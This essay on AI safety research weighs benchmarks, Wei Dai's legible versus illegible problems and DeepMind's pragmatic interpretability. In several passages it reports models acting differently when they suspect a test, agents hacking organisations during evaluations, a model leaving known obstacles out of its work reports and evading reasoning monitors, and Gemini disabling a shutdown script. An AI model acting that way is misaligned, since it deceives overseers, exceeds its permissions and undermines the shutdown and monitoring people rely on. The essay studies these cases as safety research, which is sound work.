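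Outside testers noticed the same tendency. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in an early version of Sonnet 4.5 on its tasks, while comparison models had rates of up to 12%. Apollo could not rule out that the model did well partly because it detected that it was being tested. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator thezvi argued that this was not the main explanation, since the model also improved in situations that showed no sign of being tests.

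Goodhart's law may apply here even if nobody tried to raise this particular score. Anthropic suspects that the model's habit of saying it is being tested is linked to a recent expansion of its safety training, which covered behaviour broadly similar to some of what the tests measure. A model trained on situations that resemble the tests can learn to behave well in such situations without becoming equally careful elsewhere.

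Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios. Haiku had often said it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to reflect what it would do outside a test. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, Anthropic reports that Sonnet mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

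The Sonnet 4.5 case supports premise 3, because a perfect score of 0% overstated how well the model would behave when it did not suspect a test. It also supports the defenders of measurement, because researchers found the problem by measuring something else in a second experiment, without which the score would have been hard to question.

### Who relies on published scores

Public benchmarks can distort companies' priorities only if companies pay attention to them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The industry participants described how their own organisations test safety, and none of the methods they described involved published benchmarks. The organisations relied on internal evaluations that drew on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave),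 user logs and user feedback, and they updated these evaluations as they learned more.

Some participants were sceptical about what public benchmarks are for. One said that companies often publicise them as "a part of PR campaign" and that nothing in particular follows from a good or bad score. Participants often did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had released. Only one regularly updated his, while the others lacked the time, the data or any sign that an update would be worth the effort.

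Participants differed on how to handle disagreement about what counts as harm, a problem that affects whether safety can be measured at all. One, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, so he organised repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling to bring them closer together. Another thought a benchmark should record disagreement, because people in different places have different ideas of what is safe. If developers keep only the cases on which everyone agrees, the score becomes more reliable but covers less of the problem.

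Five interviews are too few to show what is typical of the industry. Li and colleagues found participants mainly through their own contacts and social media, and relied on what people said about their own work. That work included bias, toxicity and mental health, so teams that test for catastrophic risks may behave differently. Li and colleagues do not name the employers, so it is unclear whether any of these companies builds the most advanced models.

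Still, the interviews weaken the claim that public scores steer companies' decisions. They fit a narrower claim, that benchmarks help researchers publish and give companies something to advertise but don't affect whether companies release a product. If so, public scores would distort researchers' careers and funders' choices more than companies' safety decisions.

The companies may still favour what they can count. A team that judges a model by counting complaints in user logs can neglect harms that users never notice, just as a team trying to raise its score on a public benchmark can neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out. Li and colleagues want companies to publish at least an outline of their internal methods, because outsiders can examine a flawed public benchmark but rarely see the tests that companies rely on.

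## Whether solving the problems leaders can see brings deployment forward

In November 2025 Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for well over a decade, argued that even successful safety research can have a harmful effect on company leaders' decisions about whether to release a system. His *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* distinguishes legible problems, which company leaders and policymakers can see, from illegible ones, which they can't. His argument has five steps.

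1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or let others deploy it, while a problem they can see remains open.
2. Solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, so it brings deployment forward.
3. Hidden problems do not delay deployment, so an earlier date leaves researchers less time to solve them.
4. Work on visible problems therefore does little to prevent an existential catastrophe, and may make one more likely.
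5. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

Suppose researchers are on course to solve a visible problem in four years and a hidden one in six, and a company will release its system once no visible problem remains. The table shows what happens if one thing changes. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Release | Solution to the hidden problem | Years in use with the hidden problem open |
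|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 |
| Researchers solve the visible problem a year sooner | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 |
| Researchers solve the hidden problem a year sooner | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 |
| Leaders learn of the hidden problem | Year 6 | Year 6 | 0 |

Telling leaders about the hidden problem removes the danger even if the research goes no faster. If a single day of use were enough to cause a disaster, telling them would be the only change in the table that helped. Dai also ranks telling leaders above working directly on hidden problems, because a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem it does not understand.

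The example assumes that the visible problem is the only thing holding up the release. If the company needed five years to build the system anyway, solving the problem in three years instead of four would not bring the release forward. The same would be true if another visible problem took longer to solve.

### Legible to leaders without being measurable

Dai's argument is about problems leaders can see, whether or not anyone can measure them. A chief executive can see at once why it would be bad if spies stole a model, although nobody can give the company's defences a score that everyone would accept. Few ministers would know why a model's calibration matters, even though researchers can measure it precisely. Dai's argument implies that even a perfect test for a visible problem could do harm, because it would help researchers solve the problem sooner, which could bring deployment forward.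 Most critics of metrics would welcome such a test.

The two complaints overlap on funding. Dai expects problems hidden from leaders to be more likely to be hidden from researchers and funders too, and so to receive little effort. He gives no data, but some researchers recognize the pressure he describes. In a reply to him, *Why do you think this work has less value*, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative explains that his job requires "some legible research" that other people find useful. A reader of Dai's post added that funding work on hidden problems is difficult because nobody can easily tell who is making progress and who is wasting time.

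The two audiences only partly overlap. Coefficient Giving funds alignment theory that few politicians have heard of, so a problem that governments don't see can still attract money.

### Two problems from Dai's list

Dai left examples out of his original post because he expected readers to dismiss them and miss the general point. Readers kept asking for examples, so he published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*.

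One entry is "Morality is scary". Dai thinks human morality often comes from status games that amplify random parts of what people value, sometimes with frightening results. Suppose people in a community win respect by punishing heretics, and each person tries to be stricter than their neighbours. An AI system that learned their values accurately and served them faithfully would help them find more heretics, and it would pass a test of whether it did what its users wanted.

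Another entry is that AI might give one person complete control over a space colony or a vast virtual world. Dai worries that this power would corrupt the person's values or reveal that they were already bad. Rulers today need soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but obedient machines would remove that check.

In both cases the fault lies in people, so a company that searches its product for faults may never find it. Dai suggests that it might be more effective to convince leaders that important problems they cannot see probably exist, and that judging a system only by the visible ones is therefore very risky. Anyone making this case would be asking leaders to give up revenue without being able to tell them what they were waiting for.

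### Companies that release anyway

Many of Dai's readers doubted step 1, which one called "the halt assumption". In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok publicly called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if leaders knew it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

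A more specific objection concerned Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had joined Anthropic. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, yet he felt bad about this move, and he worked out his argument while trying to understand why. The objector thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification, the document that sets out how a model should behave. Without Carlsmith's help, the objector argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and the specification would be worse.

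Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible problems" is replaced by problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment. His examples include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps terrorists make biological weapons. This keeps the logic intact, but the argument now covers a much smaller share of safety research, and a researcher has to guess which problems a company would wait for. A simple formula shows how confident the guess must be:

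value of solving a problem = (1 − p)·H − p·L

Here p is the chance that the company would wait for a solution before release. H is the harm that the solution prevents if the company would not have waited, and L is the harm from having less time to work on hidden problems if it would have. A company that waits would release only after researchers solved the problem anyway, so faster work only shortens the wait. With H = 10 and L = 2, solving the problem does more harm than good only if p is above 83%.

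Step 5 has a similar weakness. In the comments on *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, one reader argued that convincing a leader is not enough, because investors would pressure or replace a leader who slowed down, or rivals would overtake the company. Dai agreed that markets are a problem and thinks governments must override them through regulation or international agreements.

### When the visible problem has to come first

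Researchers may be unable to solve some hidden problems until they have solved visible ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano and illustrates it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers people would rate highly. RLHF deals with the visible behaviour of current models, but it might also build the knowledge and skills researchers need to align far more capable systems, a less visible problem.

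In the earlier example, suppose work on the hidden problem takes two years and can start only after researchers have solved the visible one. Solving the visible problem in three years instead of four then moves both the release and the solution to the hidden problem forward by a year. People still use the system for two years with the hidden problem unsolved, so the early result neither helps nor harms. It would help if something other than the visible problem determined the release date. For example, if the company needed five years to build the system, researchers would solve the hidden problem by the release date instead of a year after it.

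Dai disputes that current work is such a stepping stone and doubts that existing approaches to aligning more capable systems are promising. He would also ask Christiano whether an even less visible problem would be a better target.

### Partly visible problems and unimportant ones

Dai treats legibility as all or nothing for simplicity, but admits that it is a matter of degree. One reader pointed out that trying to solve a partly visible problem is probably a good way to make it more visible. Failure can also strengthen the case for caution. If one team after another fails to protect models against jailbreaks, a regulator has better grounds for delay than before the teams tried. So step 2 applies only to work that succeeds, and researchers rarely know in advance whether theirs will.

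A sharp line would also lead to odd career advice. Dai writes that once leaders can see a problem, direct work on it can quickly turn from useful to harmful if other problems remain hidden, and that people should then try to change direction. A team that spent five years getting leaders to take a danger seriously would have to leave just as the leaders began to listen. Another reader thought this was the worst time to leave, because a danger that people can demonstrate in small experiments has become easier to solve. Dai's claim is about equally tractable problems, so it does not address this objection.

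Some problems may be hidden because they are unimportant. One critic of the list argued that the longer a problem goes without a clear description of how it would cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. The critic proposed recording how long people had spent looking for such a description. This record would be useful because ten years without a description means little if only a handful of people tried to find one.

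A related suggestion is to leave most of the philosophical problems until people have built a corrigible AI. This is least reassuring for the two examples above, because they concern the people who would correct it.

### Fixes that make hidden problems worse

John Wentworth found Dai's argument close to his own thinking but was less worried about lost time. He objects that people often solve visible problems in ways that make hidden ones worse, and his main example is RLHF. His short comment does not explain how, but a model trained to please its raters may learn to conceal the faults they would mark down. Anthropic suspects that its safety training made Claude more likely to say it was being tested, which suggests a similar risk.

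Wentworth's version of the argument does not depend on leaders halting deployment until a problem is fixed, since a fix that teaches a model to hide problems does harm whether or not they wait for it. His version also applies to less research, because many fixes do not have this side effect.

He distrusts arguments that people should avoid an obvious improvement because others will respond badly. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, since a capable system does damage only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thinks this argument depends less on other people's mistakes, because capabilities researchers are building the dangerous systems themselves.

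### OpenAI's delays in 2026

Events since Dai wrote have partly tested step 1. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

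OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached this level. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, the earlier model tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. The release began on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

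Steps 1 and 2 predict this sequence. Leaders saw a problem and waited, engineers reduced it, and OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after its warning. Faster work on the safeguards would probably have brought the release forward. But OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, so a visible problem can hold back part of a product while the rest goes on sale.

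A second delay followed in September, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model did poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its instructions. Political pressure may also have influenced the decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

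Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), one of the company's complaints about GPT-6.1 had been how it described its work to users. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. The reporting fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1, but OpenAI could see it and released the model anyway.

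### How other companies responded

Similar failures did not have the same effect everywhere. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In mid-August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Policymakers could not have held anything back because of it before then.

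At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that no incident prompted the decision. A general wish for higher standards can therefore delay a model too. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose almost 16% that day, so investors did not obviously object, though other news may have moved the shares.

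Anthropic planned to use the pause to work on familiar problems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes engineers moving to safety, security and alignment projects and setting up systems to protect the model from theft. A delay gives outside researchers more time to work on hidden problems, but the company's own staff may spend the whole delay on visible ones.

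Six weeks may also be too short to matter much. Dai's list includes the worry that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, any one of which would be catastrophic. Suppose there are ten such problems, each with an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if left unsolved. Solving the first raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from about 0.1% to 0.2%, while solving the last raises it from 50% to 100%. A pause long enough to solve only one would then achieve very little, and a much longer pause could achieve far more.

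If delays last only weeks, solving a visible problem quickly brings deployment forward only slightly, which weakens step 4. Short delays also weaken step 5, because a company that treated a newly visible problem as OpenAI did, waiting until it judged the risk low enough, might also wait only a few weeks. Engineers can use those weeks to train a model to refuse more hacking requests, but it is hard to see what they would change after learning that human morality may be a poor guide for a powerful AI system.

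## Proxy tasks in interpretability research

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, explains why the company's mechanistic interpretability team changed how it judges its work. The team had spent much of 2024 on a tool called the sparse autoencoder. In the early months, the team improved the tool's scores but learned little about whether it was useful.

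### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know which concepts a list represents, but a single number usually helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns from examples. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each one will match a single concept, such as natural selection.

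Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = ReLU(W_E·x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D·h + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖h‖₁

Here x is the original list, h records how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the list rebuilt from those features. Training sets the values of W and b. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which switches many features off. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt list. The second part, weighted by λ, rises with the total strength of the active features, so it pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. Most researchers compared autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, or number of active features.

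Researchers also put the rebuilt list back into the model and measure how well it still predicts the next word:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal prediction error, H* is its error with the rebuilt list, and H₀ is its error when every number in the list is set to zero. If H is 2, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the autoencoder has recovered 95% of the loss. The DeepMind team found designs that improved such scores, but it did not know how low the error had to be or what a better score would make possible.

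A useless dictionary can even score well. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could rebuild every list perfectly with one active feature by having a separate feature for each list. It would be like a phrase book that contains every sentence anyone might say but doesn't explain the grammar.

Optimizing for sparsity can also distort the concepts an autoencoder learns. Text about a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". This improves its sparsity, but anyone who relies on the second feature to find mammals will miss text about pigs.

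### Tests on concrete tasks

The team began to learn more when it asked what people could do with sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, team members including Smith and Rajamanoharan reported a test on detecting harmful requests. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as those asking how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included new jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful in new ways.

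An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe limited to about 20 interpretable features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues had expected the limited probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns.

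Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. On familiar test prompts, a linear probe did only 0.0018 worse with the rebuilt activations than with the originals, but on unfamiliar prompts it did 0.048 worse. An average reconstruction error does not show whether the lost information will be needed later.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on a validation set. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, they selected one for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder probes did not help on average when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as text in another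 language, they often did worse than a standard probe.

Kantamneni and Engels report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores but no statistically significant gain on these tasks. This is the most direct evidence against using reconstruction scores to measure usefulness. They also describe how a weak comparison nearly misled them. When their autoencoder probes combined information from a whole passage, the share of datasets on which they won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes used only the end of the passage. When a competing probe also used the whole passage, the share fell to 8.7%.

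In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make small models forget dangerous biology. To rule out lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one model. Switching off a relevant feature had no noticeable effect, so they forced features to negative values. This removed roughly as much of the dangerous knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method did, but it also removed more unrelated knowledge of subjects such as history and geography. The autoencoder method appeared to do less damage to the model's predictions of ordinary web text, so which method has worse side effects depends on the measure used.

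Some of these results are disputed. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) appears from its title to reach the opposite conclusion, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) continues the same line of research. Researchers also disagree about steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford web page about a comic song on the disagreement, mentions a paper in which simple methods beat autoencoders and a reply in which, judging by its title, autoencoders can win.

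Autoencoders did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. While preparing their test, Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. In parallel work, Kantamneni and Engels used simpler methods to find similar faults, though autoencoders made the job considerably easier.

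In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. His team kept using autoencoders but stopped prioritizing work to improve them.

### When success should change a researcher's mind

Google DeepMind now asks its researchers to name a larger goal, which it calls a North Star, and a proxy task that tracks progress toward it. The researchers check the proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had made progress toward the goal, and they need a different task if it would not.

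Probability theory gives a way to make this rule precise:

odds of real progress after success = odds before × (chance of success with real progress / chance of success without it)

A team that wants to detect hidden aims in AI systems might give its method a 20% chance of being real progress. (All probabilities here are invented.) In one experiment that DeepMind's team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. If a good method has a 60% chance of succeeding at this task and a useless one has a 10% chance, success should raise the team's confidence from 20% to 60%.

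A lie-detection test would be a bad proxy if every lying model in it first wrote something like "I should lie now". A program that searched for those words would pass without being able to recognise a strategic lie. If a good method passes a test 95% of the time and a useless one passes 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence that the method is good from 20% to only 21%.

The hidden-goal experiment also has a flaw. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search for them. If this gave even a useless method a 40% chance of success, the team's confidence in its method should rise only to 27%.

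The rule relies on honest estimates of how easily a useless method could succeed, and people who are excited about a method are likely to struggle to make them. In early 2024, an enthusiast could have sincerely said that a lower reconstruction error would count as progress. DeepMind's team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, for instance by testing on different data.

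Failures on proxy tasks can be harder to interpret than successes. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post made a similar objection and added that the post's probes read the same layer of the model for every dataset, which may be the wrong layer for some concepts. The person who replied agreed that this was unfair to autoencoders in principle but expected it to make little difference, and also granted that the results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery.

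### What each side can take from the case

Nanda's description of early 2024 supports the critics of metrics. His team knew its metrics were mediocre, but he describes its thinking as "this is a number and we can try to do better on this". The team says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact, so funder pressure is not needed to explain this. The researchers were more like Wentworth's Carol, who turns to easier problems unprompted, than like Bob, whose funders reward him for small results.

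The way the team discovered its mistake supports the defenders. The team believes that without proxy tasks it would have struggled to reach its conclusion about autoencoders with any confidence. One commenter on the December post had come to similar doubts without such measurements, and reported leaving interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems because of them. But such doubts had not kept the team from spending much of 2024 on autoencoders, and it changed its plans after seeing the task results.

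The case is good evidence for premise 3, that scores miss much of what matters. It provides little evidence about premise 4, because the team spent those months on reconstruction scores instead of other technical research, and nothing suggests that it would otherwise have worked on institutions.

A replacement metric also needs to be checked. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders and scored them on eight measures. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, did slightly worse on the old scores but much better at keeping separate concepts apart. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from the same suite and found that two should not be used. One of the two tests whether, for example, deleting the features for one profession leaves a model's information about other professions intact. At one setting, the score fell as training went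 on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one.

The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit used the 113 probing datasets, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design. On several other measures, the best of four variants changed each time Chanin retrained them from a new random starting point. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested their autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

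### Ngo's objection and the replies

Richard Ngo, who works on a theory of how intelligent agents form coalitions, objected to the December post's method for choosing projects. He thinks planning around impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

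Ngo then complained that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve alignment and instead aims to write persuasive memos for politicians. He later clarified that he was not mainly criticizing DeepMind's approach, which he considers significantly more principled. He distinguishes political persuasion, engineering that makes models better aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he wants more of the science. He sees pragmatic interpretability as nominally engineering, but worries that in practice it may mostly produce evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders.

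His position only partly agrees with the critics' wider argument. He regards full-scale interpretability and theoretical work on agents as almost the only parts of AI safety that are robustly good, and for nearly all governance work, he is unsure whether it helps or harms. If he is right, funders who move money out of benchmark research should support basic science before institutions.

Rohin Shah, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the incremental work Ngo distrusts, including much of what most people call science. He expects such work to reduce the risk substantially, though he accepts that any part of it could backfire. The disagreement is partly about whether partial fixes to alignment add up or fail together once systems become much more capable. A researcher who makes one model easier to audit has helped if the fixes add up,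 but may have gained very little if they fail together.

Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, because few people remember the curious scientists who found nothing. DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research sometimes leads to breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They worry that curiosity alone can trap researchers in a project for months. They advise exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that would test the findings, and normally moving on if they can't find one.

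Two weeks would be too short for a theory that takes years to make a testable prediction. The team allows longer periods for some subjects, such as new model designs, and says researchers can continue if they see signs of progress. Other successful researchers are less strict. The team says one Anthropic group prefers to follow its curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. That group found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising when it was being tested.

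### Whether the task crowds out understanding

A critic argued in 2026 that interpretability researchers are trying to meet two standards at once: learning how a model works and improving a result, such as the rate of deception. The critic expected the second to prevail because it is easier to measure. Methods that study a model's internals take extra effort, but they have to compete with simpler methods that don't. The critic predicted that the projects that survive will be those that beat the simpler methods, whether or not they explained anything.

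The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. The researchers had studied why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. After reading the model's written reasoning, they suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that it would comply if they told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and it always did. The improved result was also evidence for their explanation. But they never needed to look at the model's internals, so the example does little to reassure someone who fears that research on internals will disappear.

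Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, citing progress in finding simple circuits that accurately describe parts of a model's computation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* credits the pragmatic approach with staying close to real behaviour and data, but argues that both the pragmatic and ambitious approaches miss something.

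DeepMind's team has continued to publish since changing its strategy. Engels has posted a collaborative paper from June 2026 and informal team updates, including one on filtering fine-tuning examples. Counting these posts would repeat the original mistake. It would be better to check whether the methods that worked on Sonnet 4.5 also stop later models from behaving differently in tests, the larger goal the team says this proxy task is supposed to track.

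## Whether measurability is evidence of tractability

The defenders' main reply to premise 4, the claim that metrics displace more valuable work, is that people make faster progress on problems they can measure, so each dollar spent on them achieves more. A problem that is hard to measure may matter more, but perhaps not by enough to make up for slower progress.

### Why feedback should help

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside draw this lesson from machine learning. In the Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, they argue that anyone who wants researchers to take up a new problem must first define a metric for it. They prefer a single number with a clear floor and ceiling, so that newcomers can see how much room is left. The test must also register small gains, because researchers find it hard to improve a method step by step if they can't see the steps. Hendrycks and Woodside want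 tests that can reliably detect an improvement of 1%, which usually takes at least a few thousand questions. The usual formula for sampling error shows why:

standard error = √(p·(1 − p) / n)

For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is 4 percentage points on a 100-question test and about 0.6 points on a 4,000-question test. A one-point gain on the shorter test would be too small to distinguish from chance.

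In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, considers automated auditing the best measure of alignment so far, though a very imperfect one. One AI system receives a scenario, such as running a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another judges the transcript. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Earlier that year, Leike had been nervous enough about deceptive behaviour in new models to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well". Without a measure, he would have had less reason to change his mind.

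Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* adds that progress toward more powerful models has been more incremental than some people feared. Researchers can therefore learn from one model and correct the next, instead of having to succeed on the first attempt.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he says alignment research has become easier to evaluate. By his account, AI systems around 2016 were too weak to be interesting to test, so alignment researchers mostly theorised. Funders had little idea how the work was going, and praise for someone's work was only an opinion. Now a researcher can try to stop a model from cheating on its tasks and see whether it cheats less. Karnofsky used to expect little from alignment research but now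 wants to "shovel people into it". He also thinks clear results make organisations healthier, because merit can replace politics. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

### A hundred research problems

If measurability is evidence of tractability, Bayes' rule can show how strong the evidence is. Suppose there are 100 research problems and 20 are tractable. People can measure progress on 60% of the tractable problems and on 20% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) That makes 12 tractable problems and 16 intractable ones measurable:

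chance that a measurable problem is tractable = 12 / (12 + 16) = 43%

chance that any other problem is tractable = 8 / (8 + 64) = 11%

For a hard-to-score project to have the same expected value as a measurable one, its success must be about 3.9 times as valuable, all else being equal. That is a large difference, but a critic who thinks the future of democratic institutions depends on the work could believe it is that valuable. Even on these numbers, a funder who supported only measurable work would miss 8 of the 20 tractable problems.

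The result depends heavily on how often people can measure progress on intractable problems. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Share of intractable problems that are measurable | Measurable problems that are tractable | Other problems that are tractable | How many times as valuable hard-to-score work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 6.0 |
| 20% | 43% | 11% | 3.9 |
| 40% | 27% | 14% | 1.9 |
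| 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Leike's essay gives one example of slow progress on a measurable problem. For much of 2025, Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AI concentrated on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which call for judgement and have no clear right answer. The team had labels for some of these tasks, so it could score its methods, but it made little progress and isn't sure why.

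Published benchmarks probably make measurable problems look more tractable than they are. Hendrycks and Woodside advise designers to remove the parts that models have already solved and to demonstrate that a new method can raise the score. This is sensible advice for attracting researchers, but it means that progress on a successful benchmark was possible from the start. We can therefore learn little from its rising scores about problems that nobody managed to turn into such a benchmark.

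The defenders' argument also combines two claims. One is that feedback makes effort more productive, in which case inventing a good test for a hard-to-score problem would make the problem more tractable. The other is that simple problems are easier both to measure and to solve, in which case a new test would not help much. A funder choosing between existing projects can use measurability as evidence of tractability either way, but a funder deciding whether to pay for new tests needs to know which claim is true.

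Data from a historical study could replace the invented numbers. Researchers could take a list of open safety problems from 2016 and ask one group of experts how measurable each problem was at the time. A second group, unaware of those ratings, would judge how much progress people had made on each problem and how much effort it had taken.

### When an estimate is mostly noise

Defenders also argue that even if both kinds of work are equally tractable on average, a funder can estimate the value of measurable work more precisely, so a high estimate for that work is more trustworthy.

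Suppose projects have an average value of 2 in some common unit, and their true values vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. A funder estimates that a measurable project is worth 6, with a typical error of 1, and that a hard-to-score project is worth 10, with a typical error of 4. If true values and errors follow bell curves, the best guess is:

adjusted value = average + (s² / (s² + e²)) × (estimate − average)

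Here s is the standard deviation of true values and e is the typical error. The adjusted value is 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 for the measurable project and 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6 for the hard-to-score project, which now ranks lower even though its original estimate was much higher. A true value of 10 would be four standard deviations above the average, so an estimate that high is more likely to come from an ordinary project that the funder has overrated.

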